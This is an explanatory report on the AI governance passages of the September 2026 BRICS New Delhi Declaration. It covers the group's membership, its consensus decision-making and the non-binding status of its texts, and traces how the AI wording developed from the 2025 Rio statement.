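# The 2026 BRICS summit in New Delhi and its commitments on AI governance

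## What BRICS is and what its declarations can bind

The 18th BRICS summit took place in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026. BRICS is a group of eleven countries, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, whose leaders meet once a year to coordinate their positions on world politics and the economy. On the first day, they adopted the New Delhi Declaration, a joint text of 140 paragraphs, some of which deal with artificial intelligence. China, India and South Africa also made their own proposals for how countries should share and govern AI, which the other members did not necessarily adopt. How far the declaration and these proposals commit any country depends on what kind of body BRICS is.

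### Members, partners and the Saudi question

Jim O'Neill, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, coined "BRIC" in 2001 for four large economies that he thought would challenge the rich countries of the G7, according to *What Is the BRICS Group and Why Is It Expanding?* from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The four governments later adopted the name. *Twentieth Anniversary of BRICS and India's BRICS Summit Presidency*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, dates the group to a meeting of foreign ministers in 2006. The leaders first met in 2009.

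| Member | Joined |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Russia, India, China | Founders (ministers from 2006, leaders from 2009) |
| South Africa | December 2010; first summit in 2011 |
| Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, United Arab Emirates | January 2024 |
| Indonesia | January 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | Official BRICS lists say January 2024; Riyadh has not clearly confirmed it |

Argentina also received an invitation in 2023, but President Javier Milei turned it down.

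BRICS also has ten partner countries, which rank below the members. The leaders created this category at their 2024 summit in Kazan, Russia. Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda and Uzbekistan became partners in January 2025, and Vietnam followed in June. Partners may attend the summit and the foreign ministers' meetings, and other meetings if the members agree. They may endorse a declaration but have no say over its adoption.

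The eleven BRICS members have 49.5 per cent of the world's people, 40 per cent of its output and 26 per cent of its trade, according to an Indian government factsheet reported by the news agency IANS in *India plays a key role as BRICS shapes an inclusive global order* (2026). The output figure matches an official BRICS estimate at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. CFR puts the share at "more than a quarter", presumably at market exchange rates, which are the better guide to what a country can spend on imported chips.

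Saudi Arabia's membership remains unsettled. India counted it as a full member throughout 2026, and so did the South African Presidency when it announced President Cyril Ramaphosa's trip to New Delhi. Saudi officials have been much more guarded. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), another American think tank, reported that official mentions of membership disappeared from Saudi media soon after they appeared, and that a Saudi source publicly contradicted South Africa's foreign minister when she said the kingdom had confirmed its membership. In May 2026 the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that the kingdom took part in a BRICS ministers' meeting "as an invited country", a day after the state news agency had called it a member.

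The September summit did not clarify Saudi Arabia's formal status. *How Saudi Arabia benefited from engaging with BRICS at India summit* (Jambi, 2026) reports that the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, came in place of the crown prince. An Indian arrival list had him landing at about 17:30 on 12 September, but Business Standard had reported the declaration's adoption by 16:40 (*Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus*, 2026). Arrival times change, and another Saudi official may have been in the room, so the timing proves little about formal status. It is still a reason to hesitate before counting Saudi Arabia among the governments that agreed to the text.

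### Who writes a declaration and who can stop it

One member chairs the group for each calendar year. The chair organises and pays for the meetings, chooses the theme and leads the drafting. The turn normally follows the order of the letters in the name, but Russia hosted in 2024, straight after South Africa, according to the list of past summits in *BRICS 2025*, from India's Ministry of External Affairs. Brazil had the G20 presidency that year, so it swapped with Russia. None of the newer members has yet had a turn. India was in the chair for the fourth time in 2026, after 2012, 2016 and 2021. China follows in 2027. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the leaders declared their "full support" for this in the New Delhi text. China will therefore be the first chair to deal with whatever the declaration left for later.

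Each leader appoints a senior official, called a sherpa, to negotiate the declaration through the year. The chair circulates a draft, the sherpas and their deputies work through it, and ministers or the leaders themselves deal with whatever is still in dispute. Much of the technical content comes from meetings of ministers and experts on single subjects, such as communications or industry.

BRICS decides by consensus rather than by vote, so any one member can block a joint declaration, as The Hitavada's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus* (2026) pointed out. This was a real risk in 2026, because Iran and the United Arab Emirates were on opposite sides of a war in the Gulf and the BRICS foreign ministers had failed to agree on a joint statement in May. The September talks ran to the last moment. In *BRICS agrees to joint declaration in test of unity despite Mideast tensions*,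 Singh, Acharya and Sharma (2026) could report a deal, citing unnamed sources, only on the Saturday the leaders met.

Because the declaration was adopted by consensus, the AI passages contain wording that no member objected to strongly enough to hold up the whole document, which is weaker evidence of support than shared enthusiasm would be. A government that concentrated on the Middle East paragraphs may have accepted the technology ones without much of a view on them, and readers can't tell from the final text which governments cared about them.

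### Why the text has no legal force

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law. In practice, the test is whether the states meant to take on legal obligations, and nothing about a BRICS leaders' declaration suggests that they did. No parliament ratifies it, it has no clause on entry into force, and no court or arbitrator hears complaints about a breach.

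The FAQ that Brazil published as BRICS chair in 2025 describes the group as a forum for political and diplomatic coordination, without a founding treaty, a budget of its own or a permanent secretariat. The South African Presidency has called it "an intergovernmental organisation and geopolitical alliance", but Brazil's description fits better. BRICS has no permanent staff to ask member governments whether they have acted on a declaration, and the chair passes to another member at the end of each year.

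The declaration's wording is consistent with this. In the English text, which the Chilean outlet El Ciudadano reprinted as *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), the leaders open by reaffirming, recognising, commending, welcoming and encouraging. The first seven paragraphs contain no deadline, no sum of money and no task for a named office. In the rest of the text, to "welcome" an initiative is to approve of it, and to support "further consideration" of a fund is to agree to keep discussing it.

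BRICS members can bind themselves by signing a separate treaty. At their 2014 summit in Fortaleza, Brazil, they signed one that set up the New Development Bank, with its own capital, shareholders and staff. They also agreed on a reserve arrangement through which their central banks can help one another in a currency crisis. The bank has since approved more than $32 billion for 96 projects, by CFR's count. A founding agreement, paid-in money and employed staff would be signs that a BRICS plan for AI had also become more than a plan.

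Even a non-binding declaration gives officials a mandate to meet and draft, and gives diplomats agreed language to use in negotiations elsewhere, above all at the United Nations. A government would also find it somewhat awkward to contradict the declaration in public a month later. BRICS describes its declarations as a "legacy of shared decisions and positions" on which later work rests. But the follow-up is often another text. In September 2025 the foreign ministers reaffirmed their commitment to carry out what the leaders had agreed in Rio de Janeiro that July, including a statement devoted to AI, according to the joint media statement by BRICS (2025). That reaffirmation was also non-binding, so it added no legal obligation.

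### The meeting in New Delhi

India's theme for the year was "Building for Resilience, Innovation, Cooperation and Sustainability", whose main words begin with the letters of BRICS. The leaders counted more than four hundred meetings and engagements in thirty Indian cities before or during the summit. That figure includes public events as well as meetings of ministers, members of parliament, officials, experts and businesses, so it doesn't measure how much the governments agreed on.

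Prime Minister Narendra Modi presided over the summit. President Xi Jinping of China came to India for the first time in seven years, and Presidents Vladimir Putin of Russia, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Masoud Pezeshkian of Iran also attended. The crown prince of Abu Dhabi, Khaled bin Mohamed Al Nahyan, represented the United Arab Emirates. Among the partner countries, Kazakhstan sent its president, Thailand its foreign minister, and Bolivia the chargé d'affaires from its embassy. India had also invited the heads of regional groupings, and the presidents of Burundi and the Philippines spoke for the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

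The declaration belongs to the members, who adopted it in a closed meeting on 12 September. The text was already final when partners and guests joined the open session on the 13th. The members still had to carry out the resolutions, as Modi acknowledged at the close of the first day when he told his colleagues that it was now "our responsibility to translate these resolutions into tangible results", according to The Hitavada.

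### What AI governance covers

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Four subjects recur in BRICS texts, and governments that agree on one often disagree on another.

Access concerns who gets to use AI at all. Training a large model takes compute, meaning advanced chips and the data centres that house them, and a handful of companies and countries control most of it. Many governments in the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, put access first because rules on dangerous models seem remote to a country that can neither build such a model nor afford to run one.

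Safety covers the harm AI systems may do, from faulty medical advice to help with cyberattacks, and ways to prevent it, such as testing systems before release and reporting incidents afterwards. Standards are technical specifications that let engineers build compatible systems and let buyers check them. International bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write many of them, and a country with no engineers on the committees ends up applying other people's choices. The arguments over data are about who may collect it, whether it may cross borders, and whether the languages and records of poorer countries enter training data on fair terms.

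A BRICS declaration sets out voluntary principles, as most AI governance does. Binding exceptions include the European Union's AI Act, which carries fines, and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024.

### Open-weight and open-source models

Much of the talk about access concerns "open" AI, a term politicians use loosely. A modern AI model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can download it, run it privately and adapt it to a local language or task. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025, under a permissive licence but without the training data.

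In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a strict definition of open-source AI that few leading models meet. It requires the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

If a ministry runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the supplier cannot switch it off. But with only the weights, the ministry cannot fully examine what went into the model or rebuild it from scratch, and it must wait for the developer to release the next version. An offer of "open-source" AI from one BRICS member to the others could mean the weights alone or everything needed to examine and rebuild the model, which would be much more useful.

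### The two United Nations bodies

BRICS texts on AI rely heavily on the United Nations, where every BRICS member has a seat and developing countries have the majority. They rely largely on two new UN bodies. The General Assembly set the terms for both in an August 2025 resolution and limited them to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they produce a report that brings together existing research on AI's capabilities, risks and benefits, and that informs policy without prescribing it. The panel works roughly like the UN's climate panel, on a far smaller scale. The General Assembly appointed the first forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

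The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups compare approaches. The resolution set the first for July 2026 in Geneva and the second for 2027 in New York, so the New Delhi summit fell between the two. BRICS leaders call for the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, but so far the bodies they can support are a panel that writes reports and a meeting that discusses them. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules, inspect a laboratory or pay for a data centre.

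## What the New Delhi Declaration says about AI

The New Delhi Declaration is 45 pages long, according to Hindustan Times' *Two-state solution for Palestine, concerns over ‘unilateral tariff’* (2026). AI did not make the headlines in either Hindustan Times, which led with Palestine and tariffs, or Sputnik Türkiye's *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni* (2026), which highlighted Palestine, Cuba and local currencies.

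People's Daily Online (人民网) carried the state news agency Xinhua's Chinese abstract of the declaration, *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026). The abstract condenses the declaration's 140 numbered paragraphs into 46 short, unnumbered ones. One deals with AI, and another mentions it in connection with industry. Zhang's English report for Xinhua has one sentence on AI, which matches the opening of the Chinese paragraph on AI. The AI wording discussed below comes from these two accounts, which do not give the paragraph numbers or full length of the declaration's text on AI.

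### Where AI comes in the declaration

The declaration has four parts, on global governance, peace and security, economic growth, and culture and contacts between peoples. The abstract lists AI in the economic part, between a paragraph on computer networks and one on global value chains. This suggests the leaders treated AI mainly as a source of growth.

The numbered Chinese text from Xinhuanet (新华网), *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), has no mention of AI in its first 28 paragraphs, which cover the whole of the governance part and the start of the security part. A few of them do touch on matters that an AI policy would have to deal with:

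- **Paragraph 10** lists technological change among the major challenges facing the world, next to geopolitical tension, a sharp economic downturn, protectionism, migration and climate change. The leaders propose nothing about technology in response.
- **Paragraph 12** mentions the surge in disinformation and misinformation, in a passage on racism and intolerance. AI-generated text and images are an obvious source of both, but the paragraph leaves them out.
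- **Paragraph 15** is about inequality. The leaders trace most of the problems behind the UN's 2030 development goals to inequality within and between countries, and express their determination to take practical steps against it. They also take note of a South African and Brazilian proposal for an international panel on the subject.
- **Paragraph 22** condemns unilateral sanctions that break international law, partly because they deepen the digital divide. This is the nearest the opening paragraphs come to a complaint about access to technology. It names economic and secondary sanctions, but not export controls on chips.

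### The AI wording

The AI paragraph in the abstract has three sentences. In the first, the leaders recognise that AI offers huge opportunities to promote economic growth and achieve sustainable development. Zhang's English version ends with "for all", the only words in the sentence about who should benefit. The Chinese abstract doesn't include them.

The leaders then say that using AI for growth and social well-being is vital to a just, fair, equal and prosperous future for all countries, especially those of the Global South. In this sentence they present AI as a means to equality and don't warn that it could also widen the gap between countries that have compute and countries that don't, or between the owners of AI systems and the workers those systems replace.

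The last sentence credits the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, which China hosts in Shanghai, with strengthening international cooperation on AI and the use of AI for good. India, which competes with China for influence over AI policy in the Global South, also accepted this wording. The praise does not amount to adopting any proposal China made at the conference.

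The abstract omits the AI Impact Summit that India held in February 2026. In May, the BRICS foreign ministers welcomed that summit, NDTV reported, and India, as host, was unlikely to accept a declaration that praised Shanghai without mentioning its own summit. The full text probably mentions it, and Xinhua's editors probably cut the reference.

The other mention of AI comes in a paragraph on industry. The leaders commend the start of work at the BRICS Centre for Industrial Competences, which BRICS created with the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). The abstract describes the centre as a platform for exchanges on how AI and other new technologies can serve industrialisation. The leaders also take note of a plan by the centre's Chinese branch to publish a collection of case studies on industrial cooperation. The exchanges have an existing organisation to run them, but they are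 a modest task and the abstract gives no budget for them.

Several nearby passages cover things AI depends on or is part of. The leaders acknowledge a working group on smart manufacturing and robotics, which deals with smart factories, shared solutions, standards and training. They call undersea cables an important basis for digital connections between countries and support further voluntary talks about them. They encourage every member to nominate a national branch of the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, a research body. They also take note of China's suggestion to create a BRICS network, with an information portal, for cooperation on the "digital ecosystem".

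The table sets out these passages by their main verb, in English translation.

| Subject | Operative verb | Who must act | Deadline | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's opportunities for growth | Recognise | No one | None | None |
| AI and a fair future for the Global South | Point out | No one | None | None |
| Shanghai AI conference | Acknowledge | No one | None | None |
| Industrial centre with UNIDO | Commend | No one; the centre already operates | None | None |
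| Smart manufacturing and robotics group | Acknowledge | No one; the group already meets | None | None |
| Undersea cables | Support | Members, by continuing voluntary talks | None | None |
| Institute of Future Networks | Encourage | Members, by nominating national branches | None | None |
| Chinese digital cooperation network | Take note | No one | None | None |

Only the passage on future networks contains a request for governments to do something specific that an outsider could later check, and it concerns network research more than AI. "Take note" is the weakest verb in the table. In UN usage it means neither approval nor disapproval, and nothing suggests that BRICS negotiators use it differently.

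### Whether the leaders committed themselves

The published wording of the New Delhi Declaration is weaker than a common summary of the summit, that the leaders "committed" to stronger AI governance, wider access to AI and less inequality.

Xinhua's abstract uses the usual Chinese phrase for "committed to" eight times, but never about AI. The leaders are committed, for example, to reforming global governance, cooperating on digital health and protecting ecosystems.

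This is good but not conclusive evidence, because the Chinese and English versions don't match verb for verb. In paragraph 2 of the English text that El Ciudadano reprinted, the leaders "further commit ourselves to strengthening cooperation", while in the Chinese they simply strengthen it. In English they "recognise" the contribution of partner countries in paragraph 3 and "commend" India in paragraph 4, but the Chinese uses one verb for both. In paragraph 7 the Chinese wording is fuller, with a "solemn commitment" to multilateralism where the English has only a "commitment". The same paragraph ends in English with "a brighter shared future for the international community", where the Chinese has Xi Jinping's slogan about a community with a shared future for mankind.

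The Chinese translation could therefore have dropped a "commit" from the English AI passage. It did not do so in the sentence on opportunities, because Zhang's English also has "recognize". In the other sentences, the English verb may be a little stronger or weaker than the table indicates.

The leaders use "commit" or "commitment" in five of the first eight paragraphs of the English text, always for broad aims such as closer cooperation or a fairer international system, so the word would not add much by itself. A promise on AI would also need to identify someone who has to do something, and the abstract's AI paragraph does not.

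The declaration's AI paragraph uses the word "governance" only in the name of the Shanghai meeting. In paragraph 8, the leaders reiterate their commitment to "greater and more meaningful participation" by developing countries in global decision-making, which would cover decisions on AI. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi closed the first day, he said, "We also emphasised that the Global South must have equal participation" in developing future technologies and the rules for them, according to The Hitavada. This was his account of the discussion as chair, and the members did not adopt it as text. Neither his remark nor paragraph 8 specifies any rules for AI.

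**Access.** The AI paragraph does not mention chips, data centres, models or training data. The phrase "for all" in the English version expresses a hope that everyone will benefit, but the paragraph gives no means of achieving this. The passage on undersea cables is more relevant in practice, because countries without their own data centres rely on these cables to reach AI services abroad, but it offers only more talks.

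Of the three claims, the one about inequality has the best support. The leaders connect AI with an equal future, and in paragraph 15 they express their determination to act against inequality. But paragraph 15 concerns inequality in general, and in the separate sentence on AI the leaders don't promise to reduce it.

The summary better fits an earlier document, the "Chair's Statement and Outcome Document" from the BRICS foreign ministers' meeting in New Delhi in May 2026. That document had a lower standing than a declaration by the leaders. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that the ministers stressed international cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. NDTV wrote that the document committed members to implementing their joint statement on AI governance.

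The New Delhi Declaration could also be confused with the AI Impact Declaration, which was adopted in the same city in February 2026. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the AI Impact Declaration, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration on inclusive and cooperative*, and it contains voluntary principles on access, trust and cooperation. It was not a BRICS document, and a promise in one declaration doesn't carry over to the other.

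The September wording is limited to points that every BRICS member would accept: AI is a great opportunity, the Global South should share in it, and some existing meetings and bodies deserve credit. Almost any government could sign that, so it is poor evidence of what a particular member intends or will do.

### Education, health, work and farming

Neither the abstract nor Zhang's report contains a passage on AI in education. The abstract's one sentence on education praises the BRICS vocational education alliance for providing a platform, exchanging information and helping vocational training develop. webindia123's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration calls for stronger people-to-people ties, women-led development* (2026) reports that the leaders also called for more exchanges in education, tourism, culture and sport. Student exchanges and vocational courses could well include AI, but the reported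 wording doesn't require it. The passage closest to training people for AI covers smart manufacturing and robotics, where the leaders acknowledge the working group's efforts to develop talent. It concerns industrial skills and doesn't address whether schools should use chatbots, how teachers should test pupils who have them, or who pays for the software.

In health, the leaders reaffirm their commitment to cooperation on "people-centred" digital health systems. These may include AI tools that read scans or sort patients by urgency, but the phrase could equally refer to electronic records and online appointments. The stronger wording of a commitment therefore applies to digital health as a whole, not to AI specifically.

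On science, the leaders stress cooperation in research and innovation as a driver of development, and want technology to improve people's well-being and quality of life. The abstract also mentions developing "new quality productive forces", a Chinese government term for growth through advanced technology. In Chinese usage the term includes AI, but the paragraph doesn't mention AI by name.

Xinhua's abstract has no paragraph on labour or agriculture, so readers cannot tell from it whether the declaration addresses AI in those fields. The abstract does summarise what the leaders agreed on health and education without mentioning AI, which is some evidence that the declaration does not address AI in those two areas.

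### Safety, testing and military AI

The abstract does not mention any risk from AI. It also does not cover the safety of frontier models (the most capable systems at a given time), testing before release, incident reporting, military AI or a new institution to deal with these issues. By contrast, BRICS leaders wrote in their Rio statement of July 2025 that global governance of AI should "mitigate potential risks".

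Xinhua probably cut the passages on risk from its abstract. About a third of the first 28 paragraphs of the numbered text have no counterpart in the abstract, and the cuts are heavier after that. By subject, 18 of the abstract's 46 paragraphs correspond to those first 28. The abstract's other 28 paragraphs correspond to the remaining 112, which include the AI passages.

The cuts also follow a pattern. Xinhua dropped all three paragraphs that praise India's work as chair, but kept the references to Chinese tariff cuts for African countries, a Chinese biodiversity fund, the Shanghai conference and China's turn as chair. In paragraph 15, it kept the sentences on poverty and removed those on inequality. It also removed the possible fund for startups and the condemnation of the April 2025 terrorist attack in Pahalgam, which The Hitavada described as part of a major diplomatic outcome for India.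 The AI paragraph in Xinhua's version does not mention AI safety or the United Nations, but Xinhua could easily have cut a sentence on either.

The declaration may contain a general sentence about safe or trustworthy AI, but it very probably doesn't set up a system of evaluation or require anyone to report incidents. At the summit, President Cyril Ramaphosa proposed that BRICS "should establish an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI", with mandatory reporting of serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026). He would have had little reason to propose this if the members had already agreed to it.

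There is less evidence on military AI. Paragraphs 23 to 28, which open the security part, deal with preventing conflict, military spending, nuclear weapons, women's role in peace processes, Latin America and the Middle East. None mentions autonomous weapons or the use of AI in targeting. The paragraph on nuclear danger calls for reviving arms control and supports nuclear-weapon-free zones, but does not mention keeping AI out of launch decisions. However, the security part continues well past paragraph 28. The Hitavada reports that the declaration also deals with cyber fraud and cross-border scam networks, which the abstract omits, so the abstract could also have omitted a sentence on military AI.

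Of these, a new institution is the least likely to have been overlooked. The bodies praised in the abstract already exist, the leaders took note of China's suggestion for a digital network, and the startup fund has only reached "further consideration". Ramaphosa was asking BRICS to create a body for evaluating AI, which also suggests that it had not yet created one.

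## How the BRICS position on AI developed from Rio to New Delhi

Most of the AI wording in the New Delhi Declaration is older than the summit. The leaders took their main AI paragraph almost unchanged from a document from their foreign ministers' meeting in May 2026. That document drew on India's AI summit in February and the Rio statement of July 2025.

Xinhua's abstract omits most of this, including the leaders' commitment on AI and their attention to its risks. webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) gives a much fuller account. It reports that the leaders committed to implementing the Rio statement, called for better access to AI resources and wanted AI to be safe and reliable. They also addressed AI in education, health, energy, finance and intellectual property, and congratulated India on its February summit. The common summary that the leaders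 "committed" to AI governance and access is more accurate than the abstract suggests, although they did so indirectly, by committing to implement the Rio statement.

webindia123 mostly paraphrases, so a phrase missing from its account may still be in the declaration.

### The Rio statement of July 2025

BRICS leaders adopted the Rio statement on 6 July 2025. *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025) describes it as the first BRICS document on global AI governance agreed at leader level. New India Samachar (2025), an Indian government magazine, wrote that AI governance had gained prominence on the BRICS agenda for the first time.

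BRICS published the full statement, which contains 21 guidelines, all limited to non-military AI. Governments are supposed to apply them through national law, international frameworks and shared technical standards. Many of the guidelines use "must" or "should" but are less strict than they sound, because few specify who has to act and none sets a deadline.

The leaders were most emphatic about the United Nations, which they placed at the core of global AI governance. They wrote that fragmentation and duplication of efforts "must be avoided at all costs", although their own guidelines were one more initiative from outside the UN. They gave regional bodies, and forums that include companies and civil society, a complementary role. They also promised to help get the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue running, a month before the General Assembly set the terms for both.

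On sovereignty, the leaders supported every country's right to write its own AI rules, protect its data and build up "technological autonomy", but the same statement also warned against regulatory fragmentation. These aims conflict, since eleven governments writing their own rules will probably produce different ones. The leaders' answer was compatible standards and protocols, which help engineers connect systems but don't settle whether a product that is legal in one country may be sold in another.

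The guideline on access is the most concrete. The leaders wrote that all countries have the right to benefit from, develop and use AI, and they called for cooperation on access to "AI technology and critical components" and the removal of financial barriers to research. The components presumably include advanced chips, though the leaders did not name them. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, the host, told the summit that AI must not be "a privilege for the few" (D’Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

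They were more cautious about data, saying that developing countries should get fair and secure access to good data, but only as far as laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security allow. A government could cite national security to refuse almost any request.

The leaders wanted to protect intellectual property, especially copyright, from unauthorised use by AI developers, and they wanted mechanisms for fair payment. They also wanted technology to move across borders. They called for a balance between these interests but did not say what it should be.

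*BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), a report for Brazil's public news agency, highlighted the leaders' support for open source. The leaders encouraged open-source development, partly so that outsiders could inspect and audit AI systems, and favoured specialised open models that need fewer resources. But they encouraged it only "in line with national policies and priorities", so a member that prefers closed models made no concession.

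The environmental guideline covers both AI's potential benefits for the climate and its environmental harms. The leaders wanted developers and users to limit AI's greenhouse gas emissions, its use of energy, water and materials, and its electronic waste. In other guidelines they asked for human oversight, independent audits for bias and tools to flag fake content quickly. They also urged caution about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, because a few owners could make other countries dependent on them.

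The leaders adopted their main summit text, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), on the same day. Its paragraph 16 condenses the opening of the AI statement, with small differences. AI leads to a "more equitable future" in the statement and a "more prosperous" one in the declaration. Both texts call for governance that meets the needs of all countries, but the statement has "especially" those of the Global South where the declaration has "including". The declaration also makes collaboration and access subject to "sovereign laws".

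The same eleven governments accepted both versions within a day, so a changed adjective doesn't by itself mean a changed policy. This also applies when comparing either version with the 2026 text.

### The foreign ministers' meeting of May 2026

After the Rio summit, India first chaired a BRICS discussion of AI in September 2025, when the foreign ministers met in New York. In a joint statement, the ministers called for inclusive AI governance under the United Nations and for AI "for good and for all", according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). They also mentioned equitable access to resources.

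The ministers met again in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026. They could not agree on a common account of the Gulf war, so India issued the *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026) instead of a joint statement. A chair's statement lets the host record what most participants supported and note where they differed. In paragraph 21, India acknowledged "differing views among some members" on the Middle East and listed the kinds of positions they took.

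Two other paragraphs, on Gaza and on shipping in the Red Sea, note that an unnamed member had reservations, but the AI paragraph has no such note. The war prevented the ministers from issuing a joint statement, and there is no sign that AI contributed to the failure.

In paragraph 49, the ministers recognised AI's "immense opportunity" for growth and sustainable development. They said international cooperation should make AI resources more accessible, keep AI safe and inclusive, improve its energy efficiency, support science, develop trustworthy technology and reduce risks. They congratulated India on its February summit, acknowledged the Shanghai conference, and committed to implementing the Rio statement.

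Much of this list comes from India's AI Impact Declaration of February (Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Paragraph 49 includes five of the declaration's seven themes, one of them ("economic growth and social good") in identical words, but omits developing human capital and broadening access for social empowerment. "Democratizing AI resources", which suggests a shift in who controls them, became "enhancing accessibility of AI resources", which could be achieved just by lowering subscription prices.

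In the next paragraph, on jobs, the foreign ministers recognised that AI creates work but may also displace workers and increase inequality. BRICS labour ministers used much the same language in 2025, but they also committed their countries to investing in digital skills and protecting workers' rights, as BRICS Brasil reported. In May 2026 the foreign ministers only encouraged closer labour cooperation.

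### The science academies' statement

The BRICS national science academies, which advise governments but can't commit them, also issued a joint statement on AI in 2026. They started from a blunter assessment than the ministers did: AI capability is concentrated in a few countries and firms, which deepens the digital divide (BRICS Science Academies, 2026).

The academies discussed materials and manufacturing, health, climate, farming and disasters, and acknowledged the limits of AI in each. Members already use AI to screen for tuberculosis and read retinal images, for example, but the academies warned that such systems can be biased or poorly suited to local patients. Disaster warnings depend on reliable historical data, which poorer countries often lack. The academies also said that AI should supplement human farm advisers, not replace them.

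The academies suggested cooperating through researcher exchanges, joint research programmes and multilingual models trained on material from the developing world. They also suggested a BRICS AI Research and Innovation Network, which could run pilot projects, share standards and ethical guidelines, and benchmark AI tools. This would give BRICS something like a technical body for AI, but the academies called it only "one possible mechanism" and did not specify a budget or host. Neither webindia123 nor Xinhua reports that the leaders took it up.

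Academies from eight of the eleven members and five partner countries endorsed the statement. The academies of Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not listed, but they may not have taken part, since the academies describe the endorsement as unanimous among participants. On regulation, the academies stayed close to the Rio position on sovereignty and wrote twice that AI rules should respect each country's circumstances.

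### What changed from one text to the next

The table compares the Rio statement with the AI wording in the two New Delhi texts. The last column is based on webindia123's account and Xinhua's abstract.

| Subject | Leaders, July 2025 | Ministers, May 2026 | Leaders, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | AI technology, critical components and finance | AI resources | AI resources |
| Risks | Global governance should mitigate them | International cooperation should mitigate them | International cooperation should mitigate them |
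| United Nations | At the core of AI governance | Not in the AI paragraph | Not in the reported AI passages |
| Open source | Encouraged | Not in the AI paragraph | Not in the reported AI passages |
| AI's environmental cost | Emissions, energy, water, materials and waste | Energy efficiency | Energy efficiency |
| Copyright | Protection and fair payment | Not in the AI paragraph | Protection and fair payment, with regard to developing countries' needs |

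**Access to AI resources.** In Rio the leaders asserted a right to develop AI and asked for help with components and money. By May the ministers had reduced this to "AI resources", and the leaders kept that wording in September. "Resources" can cover chips, data, models or training courses, so a supplier can satisfy it with whichever is easiest to give. The ministers dropped "equitable" from the phrase in May, but in October 2026 representatives of the BRICS parliaments backed "equitable access to AI for the Global South", according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

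In Rio in 2025 and in New Delhi in May 2026, BRICS members called for "mitigating potential risks" from AI, but they proposed different means. The leaders in Rio called for "global governance of AI" with the UN at its core. The ministers in New Delhi called for "international cooperation", which two governments can carry out on their own. They used "governance" only in the names of the Shanghai meeting and the Rio statement, and did not mention the UN in the AI paragraph. They had not turned against the UN, because three paragraphs later they stressed its central role in talks on the security of digital technology.

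In September 2025, the foreign ministers used the phrase "for good and for all" to describe their general aim for AI. By May 2026, they were using it to acknowledge the contribution to cooperation made by one member's event, China's Shanghai conference. The leaders repeated this acknowledgement at the summit.

Some of the Rio wording returned in September. The May AI paragraph does not mention intellectual property, but the leaders now recognised the importance of protecting it when developers train AI and called for fair payment to rights holders. They added that payment should respect developing countries' needs and priorities, which a government could cite to keep fees low for its own AI companies. They also repeated, nearly word for word, a Rio sentence about AI misrepresenting cultures that are poorly represented in its training data.

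BRICS negotiators routinely reuse text. The leaders used the same ten adjectives, in the same order, to describe a better international system in Rio and in New Delhi, and the ministers also used them in May. A repeated phrase is therefore little evidence of how much members care about an issue. A change in wording is more informative because somebody had to propose it and everyone else had to accept it.

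In Rio, the leaders wanted a greater voice for developing countries "especially from Africa and Latin America and the Caribbean", and the ministers repeated the phrase in May. By September the leaders had added Asia, as El Ciudadano's English text shows. The texts don't show who asked for the addition. India, China, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates would all have had a reason to ask for it, and so might a Brazilian diplomat who wanted something in return. On AI, China gained praise for its conference and India for its summit. This looks like a trade, but no published draft shows that either government made one.

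### Whether New Delhi went further than Rio

The BRICS position on AI arguably developed between the Rio and New Delhi summits. In Rio the leaders agreed on guidelines, and in New Delhi they committed to implementing them. They also turned the May paragraph from a chair's text into one that every member accepted.

The leaders were also more specific about where governments might use AI. webindia123 reports passages on using it to manage electricity grids and prepare for health emergencies. It also reports a discussion paper on AI and the green economy, and cooperation between patent and copyright offices on AI applications. Financial authorities are to share their experience of AI and cybersecurity, and the leaders stressed the importance of annual cyber exercises. In education, they encouraged cooperation on the safe and "human-centred" use of AI. Some of this may continue older work, but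 it gives officials topics to discuss.

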